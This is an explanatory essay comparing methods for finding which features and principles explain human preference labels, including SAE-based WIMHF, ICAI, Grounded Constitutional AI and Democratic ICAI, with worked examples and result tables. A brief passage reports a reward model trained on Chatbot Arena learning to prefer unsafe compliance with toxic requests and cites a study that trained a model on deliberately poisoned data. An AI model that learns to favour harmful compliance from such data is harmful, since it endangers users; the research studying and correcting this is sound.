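K-means is a special case of the same formula, with only one active feature per comparison, its activation fixed at 1, and the cluster's centre as $d_j$. An SAE allows several active features and lets their activations vary, but it is still trained to reconstruct the differences as accurately as possible without using the labels. It therefore finds the ways responses differ most, whether or not the annotators cared about them.

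### Describing the features

The features initially have no names. For each one, GPT-5 reads five comparisons with activations in the top 5% and describes what distinguishes the two responses. It does this five times, with different comparisons each time. GPT-5 mini then applies each description to 300 other comparisons in which the feature is active, and labels whether A, B or neither fits it better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's activations. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

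This threshold is low. With 300 comparisons and 32 features, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18, which accounts for 3% of the variation in the activations. The average fidelity across seven datasets was 0.33. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because GPT-5 mini gives only three possible answers. If the activations followed a normal distribution, always picking the correct response would give a fidelity of about 0.80.

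Movva and colleagues compared the SAE with two simpler sources of 32 features: the embedding coordinates with the highest variance, and PCA.

| Source of features | Average fidelity | Features with a passing description | Passing and distinct from one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding coordinates | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE is clearly the best of the three. But GPT-5 also wrote passing descriptions for more than a third of the individual embedding coordinates, which aren't expected to mean much on their own. So a passing description is weak evidence that a feature stands for one clear concept.

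Another reason for caution is that an SAE can score well on interpretability even when part of it stays close to random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the internal states of language models. Those with part of the network kept at or near random values scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. These SAEs had over 70,000 features, so random directions had far more chances to fit something than they would with 32. Movva and colleagues did not test a partly random SAE, so we don't know how much of the 0.33 comes from training.

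Fidelity also depends on how the LLM interprets the description. Clifford and colleagues found that two different LLMs applying the same principle to a comparison agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time. A single LLM repeating the task gave the same answer 81% of the time.

### Two features that disagree

To find out which features matter to annotators, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature:

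$$P(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the difference in word count, which they include to separate a feature's effect from the effect of length. A positive $\beta_j$ means that annotators tended to choose the response with more of the feature. They scale the activations to a standard deviation of 1, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{\beta_j}$. (They write "log-odds" instead of "odds", which is a slip.) They also report the change in win rate, which is how much the predicted probability of winning rises when the feature is stronger in A than in B.

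To predict labels, a single regression adds up the contributions of all the features. Suppose a user asks how to get into their car without the key. Response A declines to explain and gives a neatly formatted list of locksmiths. Response B explains a method in a plain paragraph of the same length. Two features are active, and both are positive because A has more of each. The numbers are invented, but the weights have the same signs as those Movva and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena.

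| Feature | Activation $z_j$ | Weight $\beta_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses headings and lists | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| refuses the request | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.50 |
| Sum | | | −0.78 |

With $\alpha=0$, the sum gives response A a 31% chance of winning. The formatting alone would have given it 67%, and the refusal alone 18%.

K-means would have to assign this comparison to a single cluster. If it grouped the comparison with others about formatting, the label would look like an exception to the annotators' preference for lists. In the regression, the same comparison helps estimate both weights.

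### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. They write the probability of a comparison, with prompt $p$, responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and label $y$, as

$$P(p)\cdot P(r_A,r_B\mid p)\cdot P(y\mid r_A,r_B,p).$$

The middle factor describes how the responses were produced, and it determines the measurable preferences. If the two responses in each pair never differ in some respect, no number of labels will show whether people care about it. All twelve responses in the six invented comparisons about roses, cars and history were equally polite, so that dataset could not have measured a preference for politeness. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the label, and they depend on the last factor.

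Two real datasets show the difference. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer dataset, were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and the SAE mostly found differences in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model asked for four responses with "diverse values", and the SAE's features there are about content, such as whether a response mentions sustainability or recommends luxury options.

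The SAE and the descriptions need no labels, so a developer can look at the features before paying anyone to annotate. This isn't possible with the ICAI algorithm, which derives its principles from labels.

### How well the features predict labels

The seven datasets are Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, hh-rlhf, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF, and Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues removed most questions with an objectively correct answer, because annotators may judge answers to these mainly by correctness, which text embeddings are unlikely to capture.

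They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random comparison won by A above a random comparison won by B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, so these figures are not comparable with the agreement percentages from the ICAI experiments. As a benchmark, they fine-tuned a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on each dataset. They also fitted a regression to all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference. The last column shows how much of the reward model's gain over guessing the SAE features retain.

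| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding difference | 32 SAE features | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

On average, the SAE features keep 84% of the gain from the full embedding difference. Reducing 1,536 numbers to about four active features therefore loses fairly little of the gain, and more of the loss comes from using embeddings in the first place.

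Henneking and Beger attributed their low accuracy on hh-rlhf to responses that were too similar, but the reward model's AUC on that dataset is the second highest of the five. The labels are therefore predictable, at least in this version of the data, which has a different mix of conversations. The methods that reduce them to a short list of simple features or rules miss most of the pattern.

Part of the reason may be that the weights are the same for every prompt. When Movva and colleagues added prompt-response interactions to the full-embedding regression, its AUC on hh-rlhf rose from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than on the average dataset. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also studied hh-rlhf and found that individual features had weak effects while combinations of features mattered. A model that only adds up each feature's separate contribution can't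 represent such combinations.

Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, which allowed a different kind of check. An LLM checked 5,000 explanations against the features active in the same comparison. In 60.4% of cases, at least one active feature matched something in the explanation, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The LLM was told to ignore direction, so a match shows that the annotator mentioned the feature, but not that the regression had the right sign. Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the most predictive features. By majority, they found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

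### A comparison with the ICAI algorithm

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from WIMHF with the top ten principles from the ICAI algorithm on each of five datasets. They put each set of ten in its own regression and counted how many significantly predicted the labels. A feature that repeats another is less likely to be significant in such a regression. Across the five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. When both sets were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles remained significant in the joint regression, compared with only four of WIMHF's features.

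This test favours WIMHF in one respect. The values for an ICAI principle came from an LLM that read the principle and picked a response. The values for a WIMHF feature appear to be the SAE's activations, which also record how strongly the responses differ and don't depend on the feature's written description. The comparison therefore doesn't show that WIMHF's descriptions predict labels better than ICAI's principles do. Having the same LLM apply both lists and measuring the reconstruction accuracy would test this, but Movva and colleagues don't report such a test.

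Movva and colleagues also found that ICAI's principles were broader, such as preferring a response that "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", and that none of its top ten on Chatbot Arena mentioned formatting or unsafe content. These omissions may be due more to the ranking and the particular run than to the approach, because Findeis and colleagues did find a preference for numbered lists on Chatbot Arena when they tested 400 principles. Movva and colleagues consider the methods complementary because each contributed significant features to the joint regression.

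### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

The table lists some of the features that predicted labels. The change in win rate is in percentage points, with length held constant. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the feature is active and corresponds to a principle's coverage.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
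| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| hh-rlhf | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

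Refusal had the largest effect on preference of any feature in Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons where this feature was most active and found that one response usually declined a toxic request while the other complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Annotators in hh-rlhf tend to prefer the refusal, so developers who mix the two datasets are training on contradictory labels.

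The researchers then flipped the labels of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which this feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper reports this gain of 37 percentage points as "+37%". Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The new model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Accuracy on the other parts of the test didn't change significantly.

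Flipping labels also affects leaderboards. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ratings with the new labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The visitors meant to choose the responses they chose, so flipping their labels overrules them rather than correcting a mistake. The experiment also doesn't show that the repair requires an SAE, since an LLM could search for refusals directly once the problem is known. The SAE was useful for discovering the problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, recommends them for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

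Developers can also keep the labels unchanged and adjust the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use SAE features to find unwanted patterns in preference data and then train with the reward $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y)$. Here $r$ is the original reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They tested this and three other remedies on a model trained with deliberately poisoned data. The remedies substantially reduced traits such as overconfidence, though results varied by trait and remedy.

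The sustainability feature in the table shows why a weight should not be read too literally. Community Alignment's annotators were probably objecting to irrelevant advice rather than to environmentalism. Three quarters of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues looked at the comparisons, they found people asking for outfit ideas or help with building a website and getting a lecture about the environment. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about it.

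### Weights for individual annotators

So far every annotator has had the same weights. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much a weight varies between people. They assume that annotator $a$ has a personal weight for feature $j$, drawn from a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a}\sim\mathcal N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2).$$

A large $\tau_j$ means people disagree about the feature. The most divisive feature was prose instead of lists, with an average weight of −0.37 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but with these numbers about 19% should have a positive weight and prefer prose, close to the paper's own estimate of 18%.

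The researchers then adjusted only this weight for each person, starting from the average and using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions for the same people's other conversations by up to 1.1% in AUC. The gain is small, but it comes from one feature, and a developer can see exactly what the system has adapted to. The developer can let users have more prose without also giving them more of the political opinions they already hold.

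The weights also differed significantly between demographic groups for several features, including sustainability and prose. Such differences may be too small to improve predictions. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model with one set of feature weights for everyone scored 65.59 at predicting choices. Adjusting the weights by demographics lowered the score by 0.32 points, and adjusting them by people's stated priorities lowered it by 0.06. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

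### What changes without hard clusters

Topics were a problem for Kostolansky's clusters because a comparison grouped by topic could not also be grouped by the reason for the preference. WIMHF also has topic features, such as "doesn't discuss food or cooking" for Community Alignment and one about abortion for PRISM. But each topic feature is only one of 32 features, the regression can give it a weight near zero, and the other features can still describe the same comparison.

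Sparse features can also capture rare patterns. One PRISM feature, the lack of substantive information about Israel and Palestine, is active in only 2% of comparisons and lowers the win rate by 18 points. The ICAI algorithm would discard a principle with that coverage.

Researchers still have to choose the number of features, as with $k$ in k-means. Increasing it from 32 to 128 did not improve label prediction, but on Community Alignment it raised the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72. A list of 32 features is therefore a convenient summary, but weak evidence of how many preferences the data contains.

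The features can only represent what the embedding represents. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of hh-rlhf with a different embedding model and concluded that the features were very similar. They matched each feature to the closest one in the other run, which produces a pair even when the two features differ, and published five pairs. Four look convincing. The fifth matches withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with giving a brief answer that lacks detail, which are different reasons for choosing between responses.

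Training a representation on the choices themselves, as Kostolansky had proposed, improves prediction but makes the features harder to describe. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tried this on the verdicts of three LLM judges. SAE features from ordinary embedding differences reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of the 32 features had a passing description. When the researchers trained a network to predict the verdicts and took the features from its second-to-last layer, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.84, but only four to six features had a passing description.

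WIMHF also needs much more data than the ICAI algorithm. A feature is active in 12.5% of comparisons on average, so finding 300 examples to check its description takes about 2,400 comparisons beyond those used for training. A feature active in only 4% of comparisons takes 7,500. Findeis and colleagues wrote principles for a single Chatbot Arena user from 12 choices. WIMHF could estimate a few weights from so little data, but only for features it had already learned from other people's comparisons.

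## Adding reasons to each comparison before merging

The methods described so far infer people's reasons from the responses and the labels. In January 2026, Henry Bell and three colleagues at Duke University introduced Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI) in *Beyond Preferences*. This bottom-up method uses data in which annotators explained their choices in writing. In the team's survey, 41 of 51 people preferred GCAI's constitution to one from the ICAI algorithm. But GCAI also drew on a separate survey about how AI should behave, so the result doesn't show how much the written reasons helped. Democratic ICAI, published in June 2026, gets its reasons from a debate between LLM personas.

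### One label, several reasons

Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask what this means. The first apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The second is longer, names the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second.

The annotator found the first response "a little snarky" and its request for English dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might instead conclude that the annotator wanted more detail. A principle about detail would have matched the label but misstated the annotator's reason.

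Bayes' rule shows why the label can't settle the matter. For two possible reasons $r_1$ and $r_2$ and a label $y$,

$$\frac{P(r_1\mid y)}{P(r_2\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid r_1)}{P(y\mid r_2)}\cdot\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}.$$

Someone who wanted detail would have chosen the second response, and so would someone who wanted courtesy. The first fraction on the right is therefore about 1, so the label barely changes the odds between the two reasons. If an LLM assigns detail four times the probability of courtesy before it receives the label, it should assign about the same ratio afterwards.

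GCAI's written reasons come from an Nvidia dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five annotators judged most comparisons. Each annotator rated both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picked one and explained why, usually in about four sentences.

The annotators also had guidelines to value following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. Their explanations therefore partly reflect the guidelines. When Wang and colleagues had an LLM classify the explanations, 77.5% discussed helpfulness and 61.4% correctness, but only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or politeness. The flurk comparison, which was decided by tone, is therefore unusual. Bell and colleagues don't measure how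 often a written reason contradicts what an LLM would have guessed without it.

### From a written reason to a principle

GCAI gives GPT-4.1 mini the prompt, both responses and the annotator's explanation, and asks for a principle that applies beyond the conversation. The model should write only one principle unless the explanation clearly contains several. ICAI has no explanation to use, so it asks for several guesses instead.

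In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an in-depth explanation but forgets to name the topic. The annotator preferred the response that outlined how it would explain the topic, because its plan was more structured and detailed. The LLM turned this into two principles, one about providing a clear plan and one about using structured and specific information. It could probably have inferred both from the responses alone. Written reasons make a difference only when the obvious inference is wrong or several are equally plausible.

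GCAI then embeds the principles and merges similar ones by hierarchical clustering. This procedure starts with each principle in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, until even the closest are further apart than a set threshold. Bell and colleagues use a threshold of 0.42. They call it a similarity threshold, but it must be a distance, because they later lower it to 0.3 to merge only near-identical principles. If they define distance as one minus the cosine similarity, 0.42 corresponds to a similarity of 0.58.

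They prefer hierarchical clustering to k-means because it doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. Suppose a dataset yields three principles about brevity, three about admitting uncertainty and one about politeness. With $k=2$, k-means has to put unrelated principles together. With $k=4$, it has to split the brevity or uncertainty principles, which leaves a duplicate. Hierarchical clustering can leave politeness by itself and merge the others into two groups, without anyone specifying that there should be three.

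Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Bell and colleagues chose 0.42 because it seemed to suit their data. But a threshold is easier to reuse than a number of clusters. If a larger dataset contains new kinds of principle, hierarchical clustering can form new clusters for them, while k-means would need a new $k$.

For each cluster, GCAI has the larger GPT-4.1 model summarise the five principles closest to the centre into a single principle. Bell and colleagues also tried summarising entire clusters, but the LLM tended to list every detail.

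An LLM then votes with each summarised principle, as in the ICAI algorithm. If a principle gets $C$ votes right and $I$ wrong, its score is

$$\frac{C}{C+I+9}.$$

Without the 9, this would be the principle's accuracy where it applies. The 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. The ICAI algorithm ranks by $C-I$ instead, which can order principles differently, as three invented principles show.

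| Comparisons it applies to | Correct votes | ICAI score | GCAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 0.59 |

The ICAI algorithm would rank the broadest principle first. GCAI ranks the one that applies to 200 comparisons first, because it is more accurate and common enough that the penalty barely lowers its score. But the penalty also means that a principle that is right in all eight comparisons it applies to scores 0.47, slightly less than one that applies to 1,000 comparisons and is right half the time. Adding to the numerator as well would avoid this, since rare principles would then move towards 0.5 instead of 0.

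### Principles from survey statements

Bell and colleagues call the principles derived from comparisons "contextual". They expect these to miss rules that models already follow, because annotators seldom see a response that breaks one. Movva and colleagues described the same limit when they distinguished what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. Half of GCAI's constitution therefore consists of "general" principles, which come from people's statements about how AI should behave.

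The statements come from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants live in 75 countries. Participants wrote them before talking to any of the models, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reprints the survey question, which begins "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave" and asks for two to five sentences. GPT-4.1 splits each answer into separate principles. One participant wanted an AI that is friendly, is never vile or unethical, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. GPT-4.1's list covers the first three requests but leaves out respect, so this step can lose information too.

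To compare the two sources, Bell and colleagues counted keywords in the written reasons and the survey answers. The table gives, for each theme, the share of texts that contain at least one of its keywords.

| Theme | Reasons for choices | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
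| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

The contrast fits their argument, but the dataset exaggerates it. Nvidia's collectors had excluded unsafe prompts and responses, so the annotators had little reason to mention safety. The guidelines also list correctness near the top of their priorities and don't include tone. Annotators without such guidelines might have written more about tone.

### Proportionally fair clustering

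GCAI groups the survey principles by a different method, which is meant to keep any sizeable group of similar views from disappearing. K-means doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we sort six principles into three clusters. Two are identically worded requests for politeness, two are identically worded requests for friendliness, and the last two are about poetry and chess. Politeness and friendliness are close together, while poetry and chess are far from everything else. K-means gives poetry and chess a cluster each and puts politeness and friendliness together in the third, because this keeps the squared distances small.

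Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, use the same arrangement of points to show how this can be unfair. Each pair makes up a third of the data, so each should be able to claim one of the three centres. In general, with $n$ points and $k$ centres $X$, a group $S$ of at least $n/k$ points has a justified complaint if there is another possible centre $y$ that is closer to every member than the centre it has now:

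$$d(i,y)<\min_{x\in X}d(i,x)\quad\text{for all } i\in S.$$

A clustering is proportional if no group has such a complaint. Chen and colleagues imagine choosing sites for three parks in a region with two dense towns and a distant, spread-out suburb, each home to a third of the population. Minimising the total distance puts two parks in the suburb and makes the towns share one. A proportional solution puts one park in each place.

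Their algorithm, Greedy Capture, draws a ball around every possible centre and expands all the balls at the same rate. As soon as a ball contains $n/k$ unassigned points, the algorithm adds its centre to the solution and assigns those points to it. The ball keeps expanding and absorbs any other unassigned points it reaches. In the example with six principles, $n/k$ is 2, so politeness and friendliness get their own centres immediately.

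Some datasets have no perfectly proportional solution. Chen and colleagues prove that Greedy Capture's solution is approximately proportional. For any group of $n/k$ points, no other centre would reduce every point's distance by more than a factor of $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.4. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 on every dataset.

Bell and colleagues choose the number of clusters so that each cluster represents at least three survey principles. They don't use this method for the contextual principles, because the annotators didn't choose the prompts they saw. Someone worried about privacy might never have seen a comparison that involved it, so their explanations don't necessarily represent their values.

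The guarantee applies to the clusters but not to the final constitution. GCAI ranks the clusters by the average squared distance of their principles from the centre, merges near-duplicates and keeps the five tightest. Bell and colleagues treat tightness as a rough sign of consensus, but it measures how similarly people expressed a view rather than how many held it. Three people who used the same phrase could outrank a much larger group with varied wording. The clustering also counts principles instead of people, so a participant who listed four demands has four times the weight of someone who listed one.

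These problems would matter less if everyone wanted roughly the same thing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, concludes that the consensus behind a single aligned model is an illusion. Bell and colleagues warn against reading their scores as public support. They regard a GCAI constitution as a candidate that the people it affects should discuss and ratify.

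### How people rated the constitutions

The final GCAI constitution has five contextual and five general principles. As a baseline, Bell and colleagues ran the ICAI algorithm on the same Nvidia comparisons, without the written reasons, to produce ten principles. They set its number of clusters, $k$, to 622, the number that hierarchical clustering had found, so the survey doesn't test the effect of a bad $k$.

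They recruited 101 people in the United States, and 51 of them compared the two constitutions side by side.

| Question | Preferred GCAI | Preferred ICAI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a pluralistic community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

GCAI's constitution won on every question. If people had no real preference, even a result as lopsided as 25 to 10 would occur less than 2% of the time. But the paper's win rates of 74% for coherence and 71% for acceptability leave out ties. With ties included, about half of the participants favoured GCAI on these two questions and about a third saw no difference.

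The lists' content explains much of the result. All ten ICAI principles are about giving a good answer, and several overlap, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic". GCAI's list also includes principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. Factuality was the most common theme in participants' explanations, appearing in 37% of those about their personal preference. Every explanation that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. (The paper's text gives the number of these as 70, but its table of themes has only 48 mentions of the three combined.) In half of the 20 explanations favouring ICAI, participants said its list would lead to more direct answers.

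Bell and colleagues don't identify the source of each principle, but those about harm and bias probably came from the PRISM survey, since the survey answers mention fairness 16 times as often as the written reasons do and the Nvidia data contains no unsafe material. If so, adding five principles from PRISM to an ordinary ICAI constitution might have appealed to many of the same participants. A fairer test of the written reasons would give the survey principles to both methods or to neither.

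GCAI also differs from the ICAI algorithm in how it merges, words and scores principles, and the survey can't separate the effects of these changes. It also doesn't show how consistent the result is, because participants saw only one constitution from each method. Bell and colleagues don't report how many labels either constitution predicts, so it is unclear whether the written reasons improved reconstruction accuracy.

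The other 50 participants saw six principles one at a time, three from each constitution, and rated each one from 1 to 5 on nine scales. GCAI's advantage disappeared, and the ICAI principles averaged higher on every scale, though usually by very little. Personal agreement, for example, averaged 4.57 for ICAI and 4.44 for GCAI. The largest difference was 0.25 points on fairness, with a margin of error of 0.18. The paper treats this as the only significant difference, but its table shows another, with ICAI ahead by 0.18 ± 0.17 points on whether a principle resists distortion.

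Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. This is plausible, since a person who reads only "Directly answer the user's specific request" can't notice that the full list omits harm. But the way the researchers asked the question may matter as much. Almost everyone agrees with a principle such as being friendly, so the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, and a direct choice between two lists reveals differences that are hard to see in those ratings.

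Some individual ratings are also hard to believe. Each principle had only about 15 raters. The principle about preferring natural expression to rigid structure scored 4.64 for moral grounding, while the one about impartiality and "upholding ethical standards" scored 3.53. Either the raters used the scale to express general approval or the published scores contain a mistake. Two of the paper's tables do assign six of the 20 principles to different constitutions.

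Finally, Bell and colleagues used the Constitutional AI recipe to fine-tune two copies of Mistral 7B, one for each constitution. The two models performed almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, they judged that 11% of the GCAI model's responses contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the ICAI model. Only one constitution has a principle that mentions harm, so one would expect a difference in this direction wherever that principle came from.

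### Reasons from a debate

Most preference datasets contain no written reasons, so *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs to write them. The paper studies preferences about creative work, where several criteria often interact. For example, one story may be more original but worse paced than another. Kingslin and colleagues argue that the ICAI algorithm misses much of this interaction because it has an LLM explain each comparison in a single pass.

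In Democratic ICAI, LLM personas debate each comparison and give competing reasons for the choice. For the flurk comparison, a persona that values thoroughness might praise the second response for naming the unfamiliar words, while one that cares about manners might object to the first response's tone. The method derives principles from these reasons, and an executor uses the principles to predict labels.

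Kingslin and colleagues use two kinds of executor, an LLM judge and a decision tree. The tree applies a sequence of simple tests to reach a verdict, so it can make one principle depend on another. For example, it might use originality only when both stories are coherent. A simple vote across principles can't do this, because each principle counts the same in every comparison.

The researchers tested the method on MuCE-Pref and LitBench, two collections of preferences covering several kinds of creative task. On average, the method predicted labels better than other principle-based methods and deliberative prompting, in which an LLM reasons about the responses before choosing. LLM annotators also preferred its constitutions to the alternatives.

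That last result is weaker evidence than GCAI's survey, because an LLM may favor a constitution for the same reasons another LLM generated it. An advantage in predicting labels is more convincing, since the labels don't depend on how plausible the principles sound. But attributing that advantage to the debate would require holding the executor and the number of candidate principles constant. Several personas will probably suggest more principles than a single pass, and a larger pool could help even without debate.

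Other methods can get varied suggestions with fewer LLM calls. In their version of the ICAI prompt, Clifford and colleagues ask one LLM for "DIVERSE and NUANCED principles", each about a different aspect of quality. A debate would have to outperform this kind of prompt to justify the extra calls.

Research on a different task gives some grounds for doubt. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had LLM personas propose and debate clauses for a constitution, then compared drafts written with and without the debate. The debate changed the final text's emphasis but had no measurable effect on its novelty. In two of the six model families, the persona meant to oppose the others failed from the start to keep up its role. Those personas were writing rules from scratch, whereas Kingslin and colleagues' personas explain choices already made. Quick agreement would be a problem in both cases, because the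 method needs competing reasons.

### Can invented reasons replace human ones?

A debate uses only the prompt, the responses, the label and the LLM's general knowledge of what people like. In terms of Bayes' rule, the personas can add possible reasons, but they can't add evidence about why this annotator chose this response. The annotator's explanation can provide that evidence. In the flurk comparison, it moved the odds from detail to courtesy.

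Invented reasons can still be useful in a bottom-up method, because later steps test every principle on other comparisons. This works for reasons that many annotators share, but it can't recover a reason that mattered only once or identify what mattered in a particular comparison.

Human explanations aren't fully reliable either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Some participants who missed the swap defended the response they had rejected by citing its qualities. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and some wrote only vague praise. An explanation written after the choice may be a guess about one's own motives, though the person who made the choice usually has more information about them than an LLM does.

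Even accurate explanations don't necessarily help to predict labels. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write an annotator's explanation and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on the original version of RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. They suggest that a model can learn why a response is preferred more effectively from the labels than from people's explanations, though they caution that the dataset was small and its explanations had no fixed format. GCAI instead uses explanations to find principles that people can read. A correct principle may be worth having for that purpose even if it predicts no more labels than a wrong one.

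Explanations also take annotators' time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer Nvidia dataset, limits them to one or two sentences, and they average 215 characters instead of 483. Explanations this short may be enough for GCAI, which usually needs only one principle from each.

Researchers could use these datasets to test invented reasons directly. They could hide the explanations, have LLM personas debate each comparison, and count how often the annotator's reason came up. They could then use the same clustering and scoring to derive one constitution from the invented reasons and another from the human ones, and test both on new comparisons. If the annotators' reasons were rarely missing from the debates, developers could save the cost of collecting explanations. If reasons like the flurk annotator's objection to a snarky tone were often missing, a small set of human explanations would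 show which kinds of reason the personas overlook.

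## Whether a list of principles explains the choices

A constitution can contain all the right principles and still leave open what to do when two of them favour different responses. Clifford and colleagues argue that a constitution is not a decision rule until it has a method for combining its principles. In June 2026 they tested this by keeping constitutions fixed and changing only how the principles were combined. With principles from the ICAI algorithm, an LLM judge and a simple majority vote chose different responses in about 27% of comparisons. After an LLM had rewritten some of the principles, the two methods still differed in about 22%.

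### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues split label reconstruction into three roles. The discoverer is the LLM that reads comparisons and proposes principles, and the annotator is the LLM that casts each principle's vote on each comparison. The executor turns the constitution into a single predicted label.

In the original ICAI algorithm, the executor is an LLM judge that reads the finished list of principles and the two responses, then picks one response. The votes only help select the principles, and the judge never sees them. Nothing restricts how the judge reasons, so its accuracy depends on both the list and the judge.

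Findeis and colleagues recognized part of this problem. A constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, they noted, and their general judging prompt relies on the LLM's knowledge of human preferences to fill the gaps. For individual users and demographic groups, they wrote a stricter prompt that forbids the judge to follow its own opinion.

The 2026 study compared the LLM judge with four executors that work only from the votes. Majority vote counts them and breaks ties in favour of the first response. Priority vote follows only the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training data. A decision tree and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, both learn from the training data how to combine the votes.

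### Three principles in conflict

Suppose someone asks whether their tomatoes will survive the night. Response A is "They'll be fine, but throw a sheet over them if you're worried." Response B is a paragraph explaining that the answer depends on tonight's temperature, which the model can't check. The constitution has three principles, each with an accuracy on earlier comparisons that is invented for this example.

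| Select the response that … | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| is more concise | 60% | A |
| suggests something the user can do | 65% | A |
| admits what it cannot know | 75% | B |

Under a majority vote, A wins two to one. Under a priority vote, B wins because the principle about uncertainty has the best record. An LLM judge might pick B because false reassurance could lead the user to lose the plants, or A because a sheet would protect them either way. All of these are reasonable ways to apply the same three principles.

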